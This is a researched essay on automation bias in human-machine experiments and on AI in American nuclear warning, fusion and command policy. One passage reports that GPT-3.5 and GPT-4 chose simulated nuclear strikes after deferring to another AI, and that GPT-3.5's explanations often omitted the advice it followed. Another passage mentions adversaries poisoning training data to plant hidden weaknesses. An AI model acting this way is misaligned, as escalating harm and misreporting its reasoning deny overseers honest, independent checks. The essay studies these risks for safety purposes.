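Psychologists use simulated tasks to study how people respond to automated advice. They give some participants a computer's advice, withhold it from others, and choose when the advice will be wrong. This lets them test how the advice affects decisions, whereas nobody can test whether the captain of the Vincennes would still have fired on 3 July 1988 if he had had a different display. The participants risk nothing, so these experiments are better at showing how people come to rely on a machine than at predicting how often an officer would do so in a crisis.

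### A simulated cockpit

In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation bias in aviation, with support from NASA. In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that displayed a message for each event, naming the button to press.

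The eight flights included 100 events. The aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters warned the students that the aid might make both kinds of error, and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
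| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it had not announced, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Almost a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

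These students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82 per cent on average when it was really 94 per cent. They still relied on it too much, perhaps because the joystick kept them busy and following a message was easier than reading a gauge. Operators who say they doubt a system may therefore still act on its output without checking it.

The aid raised the students' total scores by about five events in 100. The averages imply that students with the aid responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer of the 12 where it failed. If each mistake on those 12 had counted twice as much as an ordinary mistake, the aid would have done more harm than good. In nuclear warning, believing one false report of an attack could do more harm than any number of late routine reports, so an average score is a poor measure of whether a decision aid is safe.

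Professionals make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots who flew with computerised instruments and found that they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. The Vincennes crew's recollections were unreliable in a similar way. Experience may not help, since a later study by Mosier's group found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission.

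Later work confirmed the pattern in a different setting and examined how people come to follow wrong advice. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), participants supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system while an automated aid diagnosed its faults. In two earlier studies with this kind of task, 21 and 75 per cent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had skipped at least some of the readings that would have exposed it. Manzey and colleagues also identified people who discounted the contradictory readings and others who looked at them without taking them in.

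Experiments have given mixed results on whether an automated aid is more dangerous when it recommends an action than when it only gives a diagnosis. In an experiment on aircraft icing that Manzey and colleagues review, wrong information harmed pilots' decisions more when the aid also recommended a response. But in their own experiment with 56 engineering students, automation bias did not depend on whether the aid only diagnosed the fault, also listed the repairs, or carried them out. Removing the recommendation from a warning screen might therefore leave much of the automation bias in place.

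### Reliability and vigilance

Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point experiment, cite a 2016 review of this research by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera. The review reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied between high and low. This is probably because checking takes effort, and people have little reason to keep checking if the machine always turns out to be right, whereas seeing an aid fail reminds them to check.

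An invented example shows how this can cancel most of the benefit of a better machine. Suppose an aid is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and its users check 90 per cent of its outputs and catch every error in those they check. They accept a wrong output in 1 per cent of all cases. A better aid is wrong in only 1 per cent of cases, but its users check only 10 per cent of its outputs. They accept a wrong output in 0.9 per cent of all cases, almost as often as before, even though the aid makes a tenth as many errors.

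In practice, vigilance may fall less than this, and a more accurate aid may still reduce the total number of mistakes. The review's comparison also mixes accuracy with consistency, because the constant aid was higher in both. Engineers should expect people to be worse at catching the errors that remain in a more accurate warning system, but this does not mean they should make the system less accurate.

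Missile warning is an extreme case, because on almost every shift the correct report is that there is no attack. NORAD's officers in 1979 and 1980 still had regular practice with ambiguous signals, because they held about two conferences a week on possible threats to North America. That practice may have helped them recognise that the attack warnings were false. A system that resolved more ambiguous signals automatically would give its operators less practice.

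Horowitz suggests in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a small "trust gap", in which people doubt an effective algorithm more than they should, could be a useful hedge in detecting missile attacks. This is reasonable on an ordinary day, when nearly every alarm is false. In a grave crisis the same doubt would be more harmful, because an alarm from a good system would then probably be true, as the earlier calculations with Bayes' rule showed.

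### Advice from an algorithm or an analyst

Most early experiments used small groups and civilian tasks. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults on a military task, with 1,000 each from Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. In Russia and China they surveyed only city-dwellers.

The participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether they called the adviser an algorithm or a human analyst, and whether they said it had completed "extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing them. They also randomized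 whether the advice was correct.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The advice was randomly correct half the time, so it would have contradicted the first answer in about half of those rounds. If people rarely changed an answer that the adviser supported, they changed their answers in roughly 46 per cent of disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because beginners often overestimate what they know. They combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. The predicted rate of switching after an algorithm's advice was 20 per cent at the lowest index scores, rose to a peak of 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent at the highest.

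That curve fits their theory, but it is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because it counts switching to a correct answer the same as switching to a wrong one. The low switching rate at the high end of the 0-to-1 scale might therefore reflect good judgement or stubbornness. That end of the curve also rests on few people, since about three-quarters of participants scored below 0.32. Participants who had done badly during practice provide better evidence of good judgement. Their accuracy in using the algorithm's advice rose with AI background, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent.

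Participants' confidence in themselves also affected how often they switched their answers. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time after an algorithm's advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. Participants switched most often after advice from a fully trained human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they were more willing to follow an algorithm than a human.

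Many participants had good reason to follow the advice. On average, participants identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and the system had supposedly passed extensive tests. The experimenters gave both kinds of adviser the same accuracy, so they measured how people respond to a description of an adviser when they have no track record to judge it by.

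### The West Point comparison

Horowitz and Kahn had argued that the general public could stand in for military personnel in this task, because there was no reason to expect the two groups to differ. In May 2025 they and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

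Kahn and colleagues tested three hypotheses. The first was that cadets would show more automation bias than the public, because military life rewards speed and many officers lack technical knowledge of AI. The second was that they would show less, because West Point teaches them about AI and about decisions in combat. In either case, the researchers expected cadets to show less algorithm aversion than the public.

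They counted errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Wrong AI advice followed, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% (95% interval 4.4 to 12.1) | 18.2% (95% interval 15.0 to 21.3) |
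| Correct AI advice not followed, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The estimated chances are higher than the simple shares because they leave out rounds in which the advice was correct. They also adjust for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. In a simpler version of the model, the difference was 10.5 percentage points, and the standard error implies a range of about 3 to 18. The cadets were less prone to automation bias in this task, but the size of the difference is uncertain, and the cadets' estimate is based on only 20 mistakes.

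The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, so the hypothesis about algorithm aversion failed. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice. There is reason to doubt this. About half of the rounds had correct advice, so a rate of 45 per cent of all rounds means that participants "rejected" about 90 per cent of it. Many of them must already have given the correct answer and had nothing to change. The number of rounds analysed also matches the total the design would produce, which suggests that the researchers kept the rounds in which adviser and participant agreed.

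If so, the figures had little room to differ between the groups and are weak evidence about distrust. The same problem affects the paper's finding that aversion was much more common than bias in both groups. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust from confidence in one's first answer, but people who agreed with the algorithm were not averse to it.

The automation-bias result is sounder, though its cause is unclear. The researchers suggest that training may explain it, but say they cannot prove this. Cadets scored much higher on AI background, but that background made no significant difference in the adjusted comparison. Skill at recognising the aircraft may also explain the result. Practice scores made no significant difference either, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The people in the public sample came from nine countries and took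 the survey in 2022, before chatbots became widely used.

Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as fully tested, while the description made almost no difference to the young civilians. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust. That would be true in a system with accurate labels, but in this experiment the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

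### From cadets to duty officers

A cadet in this survey had a few seconds to answer, but a wrong answer had no consequences and the whole survey took about 12 minutes. A duty officer may have worked with the same warning system for years, be tired at the end of a night shift, and believe that his own city is a target. Nobody knows whether these differences would make an officer trust the system more or less. Fear might make him check everything, or leave him too little attention to check anything.

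The pattern of advice also differed from a warning centre's. The cadets had to judge advice ten times in a row from an adviser that was wrong half the time, whereas an officer might see one serious false alarm in a career. The research on reliability suggests that people stop checking a system after it has worked well for a long time. The survey also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

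Warning officers also act under orders and in groups. In June 1980, SAC's duty officer had to alert the bombers whether or not he believed what was on the screen. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that military procedures could direct people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, a danger that a survey of individuals would not reveal.

### A simulated decision to launch

A survey experiment for an undergraduate thesis more closely resembled a nuclear decision. The student presented 113 people with five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment, which the student had written to suit the experiment but presented as the work of an AI system trained on military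 data.

The first four crises were practice, and after each one the participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI's assessments were sound in all four for one group, but for another it gave an unreasonably high estimate of the risk in one crisis that was plainly calm. In the fifth crisis the indicators again suggested little danger, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and advised a pre-emptive strike.

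| Group | Chose to launch in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable in practice | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once in practice | 9.1% |

Even a participant who fully believed the AI's estimate would have accepted a one in three chance of starting a nuclear war against a country that was not about to attack. The practice results were also weak evidence, because both an excellent system and one that fails in one crisis out of five could give four good assessments out of four.

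The difference between the groups is large but imprecise. The percentages and the total are consistent with groups of 34, 35 and 44 people, which would mean three launches without advice, 11 with the reliable AI and four with the AI that had failed. If so, a rough 95 per cent interval for the effect of the reliable AI is about 5 to 41 percentage points.

Two-thirds of the participants had no relevant expertise, their average age was 27, and the result depends on a single test crisis. No group received the same advice from a human analyst, so participants may have been deferring to any expert with a good record, not to a machine in particular. A president would also hear from advisers and would probably find the decision much harder than someone filling in a survey. The experiment is useful mainly for comparing its groups, not for forecasting real launch rates.

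The student also gave the crises to two older OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without the AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from the previously reliable system, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5's explanation did not mention the advice. These models are out of date and the runs were few, but the results illustrate that when one AI system is used to check another, its agreement is not independent confirmation if it has seen the other's conclusion.

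### Advice in a group

The European Leadership Network, a policy organisation whose members include former officials, held a workshop to study how groups use automated advice in a simulated nuclear crisis. Pogrebna and Paul (2026) report on it in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*. Participants included military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. Each group worked through the same crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology, the second added false information, deepfakes and cyber disruption, and the third added warnings at points where bias might enter the decision.

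Participants described trust in AI as selective. When its output matched what their group expected, they treated it as support. One recalled, "It confirmed what we were already thinking." When the output contradicted the group, they were more likely to set it aside than to examine it. The same people can therefore show both automation bias and algorithm aversion within an hour. A group that uses AI this way becomes more confident without correcting any of its own mistakes.

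Participants also worried that leaders might take risks they would otherwise avoid if an AI reassured them that the chance of war was very low. Most experiments on nuclear advice test whether people believe false alarms, so they would miss this error. Participants noted that a group often followed whoever spoke with confidence, and that objections became harder to raise once the group had provisionally agreed. An officer who doubted the computer would then have to challenge his superiors as well.

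Pogrebna and Paul present these observations as insights from discussion, and they published no measured outcomes. Every group took the rounds in the same order with the same crisis, so even a clear improvement in the third round might have come from practice instead of the warnings. An experiment could build on the workshop by testing for selective trust, which would be fairly easy to measure by giving groups the same advice after leading them to expect different things.

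### What reduces the errors

Telling people that a machine can fail is not enough to stop them from following its mistakes. The students in Skitka's experiment knew that the aid made mistakes and the gauges did not, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Telling people that they are responsible has also done little. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a similar result in hiring, where reminding people that the final choice was theirs did not help.

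There is more evidence that seeing an aid fail reduces misplaced trust. In the earlier life-support studies, people who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to accept its diagnoses without proper checks. Manzey and colleagues found that failures affected people more strongly than good experiences did. In the launch experiment, one bad assessment during practice brought the launch rate back to about that of the group without advice.

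However, the launch experiment tested those participants only with a false warning. A low launch rate could mean that they had learned to examine the AI's advice or that they had learned to ignore it. People who ignore it would also dismiss a true warning, as Hart and Goldwater worried the crews of June 1980 would. A better test would mix true and false warnings after the failure and count both kinds of mistake. Training for warning crews should also include true and false warnings, or it may replace automation bias with algorithm aversion.

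General education about AI has a less certain effect. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, respondents with moderate knowledge of AI switched more than those with very little, so a short introductory course might increase reliance. The cadets' results are encouraging, but they do not show which part of a West Point education made the difference. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to receive AI training, which would be the most direct way to test its effect.

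The evidence that displaying uncertainty reduces misplaced trust is weak. The AI in the launch experiment showed a probability of 67 per cent, and nearly a third of the group that had found it reliable launched anyway. Workshop participants thought that graphs and confidence intervals could make a system look more rigorous than it was. Labels about testing influenced the cadets but had little effect on civilians of the same age. In the full sample of 9,000, labels mostly affected people who already trusted AI more than average. None of these studies compared a well-calibrated probability with a plain yes or no, so they don't show whether such a probability would help a trained officer.

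Changing what the machine displays can work better than changing the user. BrainFacts reports that people choosing job candidates did better with ratings on several factors than with one overall score. It also describes a 2023 study where 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, but automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes. The researchers then studied how the AI went wrong and adjusted it to give fewer misleading results. Nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so engineers who design nuclear warning systems have no real attacks to learn from.

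Research that Kahn and colleagues cite supports designs that make people engage with the evidence and verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The life-support experiments also support checking, because only a minority of people who looked at all the necessary readings accepted a wrong diagnosis. But those participants had the readings available, as Skitka's students had their gauges. SAC's officers in 1980 had no access to the radar data on ICBMs, so training could not have enabled them to check NORAD's report themselves.

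## Artificial intelligence in American nuclear warning and command

In 1987, when the Air Force was still planning to replace NORAD's old computers, Borning foresaw a new problem with data fusion, the automatic merging of reports from different sensors into a single picture. Engineers were turning to it, and a defence-industry manager he quoted thought there was now too much information for people to combine by hand. Borning understood the motive but warned that as the data grow and the deadlines shorten, people have less time to check the computer's output. A program also typically gives no sign that it is in a situation it cannot handle.

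Much of the current interest in artificial intelligence (AI) for NC3 is in doing this merging faster. The term "AI" covers very different software. "Classic" AI follows rules that people have written, machine learning finds patterns in examples, and generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, produces text or images. Many statements that AI is already part of nuclear warning refer to classic AI, the oldest of the three.

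### What is in use

The public record supports a rough division by function.

| Function | In use | Under study or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor processing | Rule-based recognition of missile plumes and radar tracks | Learned models that separate missiles from debris and reflected sunlight |
| Data fusion | Rule-based merging of warning data from several command centres | Machine learning, probably; plans for generative AI are unclear |
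| Decision support | AI analysis of data at Strategic Command, but no announced role at the critical decision points of NC3 | Software that models an enemy's reactions or suggests options |
| Cybersecurity and communications | Work to bring AI into NC3 cybersecurity has begun | Software that detects an attack on a network and reroutes messages by itself |
| Maintenance | AI models of ageing warheads, outside NC3 | Prediction of faults in antennas and other NC3 equipment |

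The entries on fusion come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 officials and specialists. Participants thought the military was "likely exploring" machine learning for nuclear forces, but this is an inference. In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026), a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, traces automatic recognition of missile plumes to the warning satellites of the 1970s. He wrote in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command, control and communications.

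Official statements are more enthusiastic and less specific. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said the command was "exploring all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to modernise NC3. In March 2025 he told the Senate that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also spoke of bridging "the gap toward adopting" AI in the nuclear systems, which implies most adoption was still to come.

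A year later his successor, Richard Correll, told Congress that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, cites this among the developments that worry him. But Correll was describing the analysis of "vast data streams" and a drive to build an "AI-first" workforce. Strategic Command also plans operations and studies intelligence, so his statement does not show that missile warning uses a learned model.

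Outside observers disagree about how quickly militaries are adopting AI for nuclear uses. Kimball (2026) wrote in a September editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were "racing" to put AI into conventional forces and nuclear command. The defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Their description fits the American evidence better. The workshop's participants also said that much of NC3 is too old to run modern AI in daily operations, and they saw this as a chance to set rules before newer equipment arrives.

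It is harder to tell which nuclear uses are funded. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funds software that defends networks autonomously and methods of certifying how autonomous systems behave in unfamiliar conditions. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI that picks out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. Hays considers all of this relevant to NC3, but these are general defence programmes, and funded research is still far from a system that warning officers use.

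AI can also influence nuclear decisions without being installed in a nuclear system. The Pentagon is building a network called CJADC2 to connect sensors, weapons and command posts across its conventional forces, using AI to merge their data. Kimball reports plans to integrate conventional and nuclear command systems. Even if the systems are not physically connected, a president in a crisis would read intelligence reports that AI may have helped write, as a chatbot apparently did in the case of the Chinese ship.

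### When one model reads two sensors

A fusion program first converts the sensors' reports to a common clock and a common map. It then matches the reports that refer to the same object, as Aegis did when it identified the Vincennes's and the Sides's tracks as the same aircraft. Next it combines the measurements, giving more weight to the more precise sensor, and classifies the object.

Each step can produce more confidence than the data justify. Suppose two sensors each locate an object with a typical error of 10 km. If their errors are independent, averaging the two positions cuts the typical error to about 7 km (10 divided by the square root of 2). If both errors come from the same badly set clock, the average is still typically off by 10 km, but a program that assumes the errors are independent will report a typical error of about 7 km.

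The same thing can happen when the program classifies what it detects, where it threatens the rule of independent confirmation. An officer might put the chance of an attack on an ordinary day at one in 100,000. A satellite alarm that is 1,000 times more likely during an attack than on a day without one would raise that chance to about 1 per cent, and the officer would wait for the radar.

In the first version of the system, a separate program interprets the radar data without receiving the satellite alarm. It reports missiles in almost every real attack, but in only one out of 1,000 false satellite alarms. In the second version, one learned model interprets both the radar and satellite data. Its developers trained it on launches that both sensors had detected, so when the satellite reports a launch, the model is more likely to report a radar track in the same place. It then treats faint echoes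 from debris as missiles when it would otherwise ignore them, and it reports a matching track in half of all false satellite alarms.

| Evidence | How much likelier in a real attack than in a false alarm | Resulting chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite alarm alone | 1,000 times | 1 per cent |
| Satellite alarm, with radar data interpreted separately | A further 1,000 times | 91 per cent |
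| Satellite alarm, with one model interpreting both | A further 2 times | 2 per cent |

The officer's screen would show a satellite and a radar in agreement in both versions, but two physically separate sensors in good working order would have become little better than one. These figures are invented, and no source describes an American system that behaves this way.

A model that uses the satellite report to interpret radar data may also find a real missile sooner than a program that uses only radar data, because when a missile is in flight, a faint echo on its predicted path probably comes from it. But using the report this way makes the radar result less independent of the satellite. Engineers can preserve that independence by interpreting each sensor separately, combining the results afterwards and showing the officer both the separate and combined results, though the system would then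 miss some faint tracks. In June 1980, duty officers had sensor data beside the computer's output, which helped them see that the output was wrong.

Separate models may still make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same simulated attacks or came from one supplier. As the earlier calculation for NORAD's warning channels showed, a small overlap can account for nearly all the double errors. A person looking at the fused picture would have trouble spotting these shared mistakes. Shanahan, whom Kimball quotes, warned that using AI to combine disparate sources into a cohesive picture "may create false confidence".

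### Learning from attacks that never happened

Developers have no data from a nuclear attack, but they can train a model on test launches, space launches and missiles fired in conventional wars. This data includes what a burning rocket motor looks like from orbit, but not hundreds of missiles at once, accompanied by decoys and jamming, after the enemy has already destroyed some of the sensors. Simulations can include these conditions, but they are based on how their designers expect an attack to look, and an enemy may have planned a different one.

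For war planning, participants at the Federation of American Scientists workshop wanted data based on "ground truth" instead of theory. They judged AI most beneficial where stakes are low, real data exist, success is easy to measure and a person can oversee the result. Recognising a single rocket plume comes close to meeting the conditions on data and measurement, but predicting what an enemy leader will do in the next ten minutes meets neither.

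Training a model to recognise false alarms is also difficult, because the serious ones have had such different causes and the next may have a cause that is not in any existing data. Developers could train the model on the moonrise of 1960 and the reflected sunlight of 1983, and it might recognise either if it happened again, but engineers achieved much the same with ordinary corrections after each event.

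A warning system's good record in peacetime is hard to interpret. A program that always reported "no attack" would have been right about nuclear missiles every day since their invention, but it would be useless. If a real system raises no false alarms in 1,000 days, its false-alarm rate in those conditions is below about one in 330 days, at 95 per cent confidence. That result does not show whether the system would detect an attack, and it may not hold in a crisis.

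Suppose that some pattern, such as many aircraft dispersing while ships jam each other's radars, causes the model to raise a false alarm. If the pattern appears on one day in 10,000 in peacetime, there is an 83 per cent chance that it won't appear during the model's first five years of service. If it appears on one day in 20 in a crisis, the chance of at least one false alarm over two weeks is about 51 per cent. Five years without such an alarm would have given officers reason to trust the model, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that they would have stopped checking it closely by the time the crisis began.

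The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* describes how an enemy could deliberately corrupt training data to plant a hidden weakness, or feed a working system misleading inputs. A state that had found such a weakness would have little reason to use it before a war. Hays adds that rival warning systems may come to react to each other. If both sides used learned models, each would be interpreting behaviour influenced by the other's model, with no chance to learn from that behaviour beforehand.

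Testing can reduce these dangers, but Shanahan says no current simulation can fully reproduce nuclear command during a real crisis. He calls exercises and war games crucial but insufficient, and recommends precaution. Borning had earlier warned that a government would probably activate a launch-on-warning policy only during a crisis, and so rely on a questionable system when it most needed to be cautious. An AI tool kept in reserve for emergencies would have the same drawback, and officers would also have had less practice using it.

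### The case for adoption

According to Hays, engineers are exploring AI that can tell real threats from space debris and solar reflections. Such software might have recognised the causes of some past false alarms. Debris caused the alarm that woke William Odom in October 1979, and a reflection probably caused the Soviet alarm in 1983. A model that removed such errors without missing real missiles would spare officers some dangerous moments.

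The second promised benefit is more time for leaders to decide, which the Federation's memo argues AI could provide by processing satellite, radar and intelligence data in bulk. Software cannot make a radar detect missiles below its horizon, so the time would have to be saved in the processing, checking and briefing that follow detection. Saving even two minutes would help a president who, by the earlier estimate, has about eight.

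A president might not get those minutes, however. Some workshop participants feared that faster analysis would instead encourage faster decisions and speed up the whole conflict. The workshop also noted that governments can create decision time in other ways. One is to wait for the first warhead to explode, as Soviet planners chose to do. Kimball wants nuclear states to move away from prompt retaliation. Doing so would reduce the pressure on a president more than any plausible gain in processing speed, although it requires forces that can survive an attack.

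AI could also discourage that kind of patience. If one state used AI to track another's submarines and mobile missiles, the second state would be less confident that those weapons would survive an attack and would have more reason to launch early. The Federation's memo and Kimball both raise this danger. A government could create it through surveillance by conventional forces, without changing its own nuclear command system.

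Advocates and critics of AI decision support describe nearly the same tool. Hays imagines software that simulates an adversary's reactions and identifies options that a tired adviser might miss. Kimball worries that a president would have a menu of countermoves "devised by algorithms" and too little time to think of anything else. Hays shares some of this worry and suggests displays that show the trade-offs between several courses of action, including diplomatic ones, instead of a yes-or-no choice.

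Scharre and Depp take a position between the enthusiasts and the critics. In 2024 they argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks, and two years later they still thought that much remained to be done to put human control into practice. Officials also acknowledge the risks. Cotton told his 2024 audience that AI offered a "decision advantage", but asked for research on cascading failures and unintended pathways in nuclear decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) expects gains in maintenance and operational planning but thinks some of the risks are inherent in machine learning.

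None of these writers wants a machine to decide on a launch, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely ever to allow it. The article sees the danger in arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines, which all affect human decisions. The disagreement is therefore about using AI for warning and advice. The case for AI is strongest in sensor processing, where developers can check a model against many real launches, and weakest for advice in a crisis, where nobody can tell whether the advice is good until it is too late.

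The Federation's publications differ on how high the stakes are when AI is used in early warning. Its workshop listed early warning among the "low-stakes" uses, at least when classic AI merges the data, while the later memo groups it with decision support as a use with much higher stakes. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 support the memo's view, because they began in equipment that followed fixed rules and still set military forces in motion.

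### What the pledges and laws require

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the official wording on the human role in nuclear weapons use, which varies more than the common phrase "human control" suggests.

| Commitment | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use | Which actions are critical |
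| US-China statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, planning, advice and any means of checking |
| Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 | Positive human actions in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use | How the president reaches a decision |
| US report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | A human "in the loop", in all cases, for informing and executing those decisions | What the human must know or check |

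In the November 2024 statement, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently. The statement does not define human control, provide for inspections or restrict AI in warning systems. Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step, and it was the first time China publicly agreed to the principle with the United States. Ford (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that the statement addressed the fear most people have, that leaders will let a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war.

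Section 1638 is a statement of policy in American law and sets no penalty. Under this policy, the use of AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the checking of messages from command authorities and the principle of requiring human action to carry out the president's decisions. A missile crew turning its keys would satisfy that principle even if an AI system had supplied every fact the president relied on. The 2022 and 2026 statements go further because they also cover informing the president.

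Congress has considered a firmer rule. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that, unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, the draft would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. The House draft instead asked the Pentagon for guidelines on AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

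Neither draft had become law by mid-November. The House narrowly passed its bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's prospects after the elections uncertain.

The administration has been pressing for faster adoption of AI. On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the change as a shift from governing first to adopting first. The new memorandum orders the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without clearly defining them.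 In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Under that policy only the law limits how the models are used, and the law barely covers their use in nuclear warning and advice.

The other recognised nuclear powers have made their own statements, as have India and Pakistan. Russia told the 2026 treaty conference that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, but it objects to terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. A UN resolution of December 2025 urges nuclear states to publish doctrines that keep AI-assisted command systems under human control. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear states about how to put the principle of human control into practice.

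Russia has a point about definitions, whatever its motives. The Pentagon's 2012 definition puts a human "in the loop" if the weapon needs an operator to select and authorise its targets. A human "on the loop" can stop the weapon but does not have to approve each action. Neither definition specifies how long the person must have, what evidence they must see, or whether they can refuse without breaking orders, so an officer who approves an AI assessment in ten seconds because there is no time to read it still counts as "in the loop".

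The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, asks what control means if leaders depend on AI assessments to keep up with events. An article in War on the Rocks goes further and argues that avoiding machine control of the weapons "does little to reduce the real risks of unintended nuclear launches". The false alarms of November 1979, June 1980 and September 1983 give this some support, because people were in the loop each time and the pledges would not have been broken. The pledges would still rule out the fully automatic mode that Soviet planners discussed in the 1980s, and having governments on record against it is useful.

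### Which failures the proposals would catch

The Federation's memo proposes a standard risk assessment for every use of AI in NC3 and in the care of warheads. Strategic Command, DARPA, the agency responsible for the warheads and two Pentagon offices would write it. The Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it with Strategic Command. Assessors would measure how often a model presents false statements as fact, using data similar to what it would handle in use. They would watch operators work with it when tired, distracted or under pressure, and they would attack the system to see how it and its operators respond. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the body that oversees the arsenal.

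In a fail-safe review, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative uses the term, independent reviewers periodically examine nuclear weapons and related systems for anything that might lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. AI would be one subject among many. The initiative argues that reviewers can no longer assume that systems behave largely as designed or that engineers can test them adequately.

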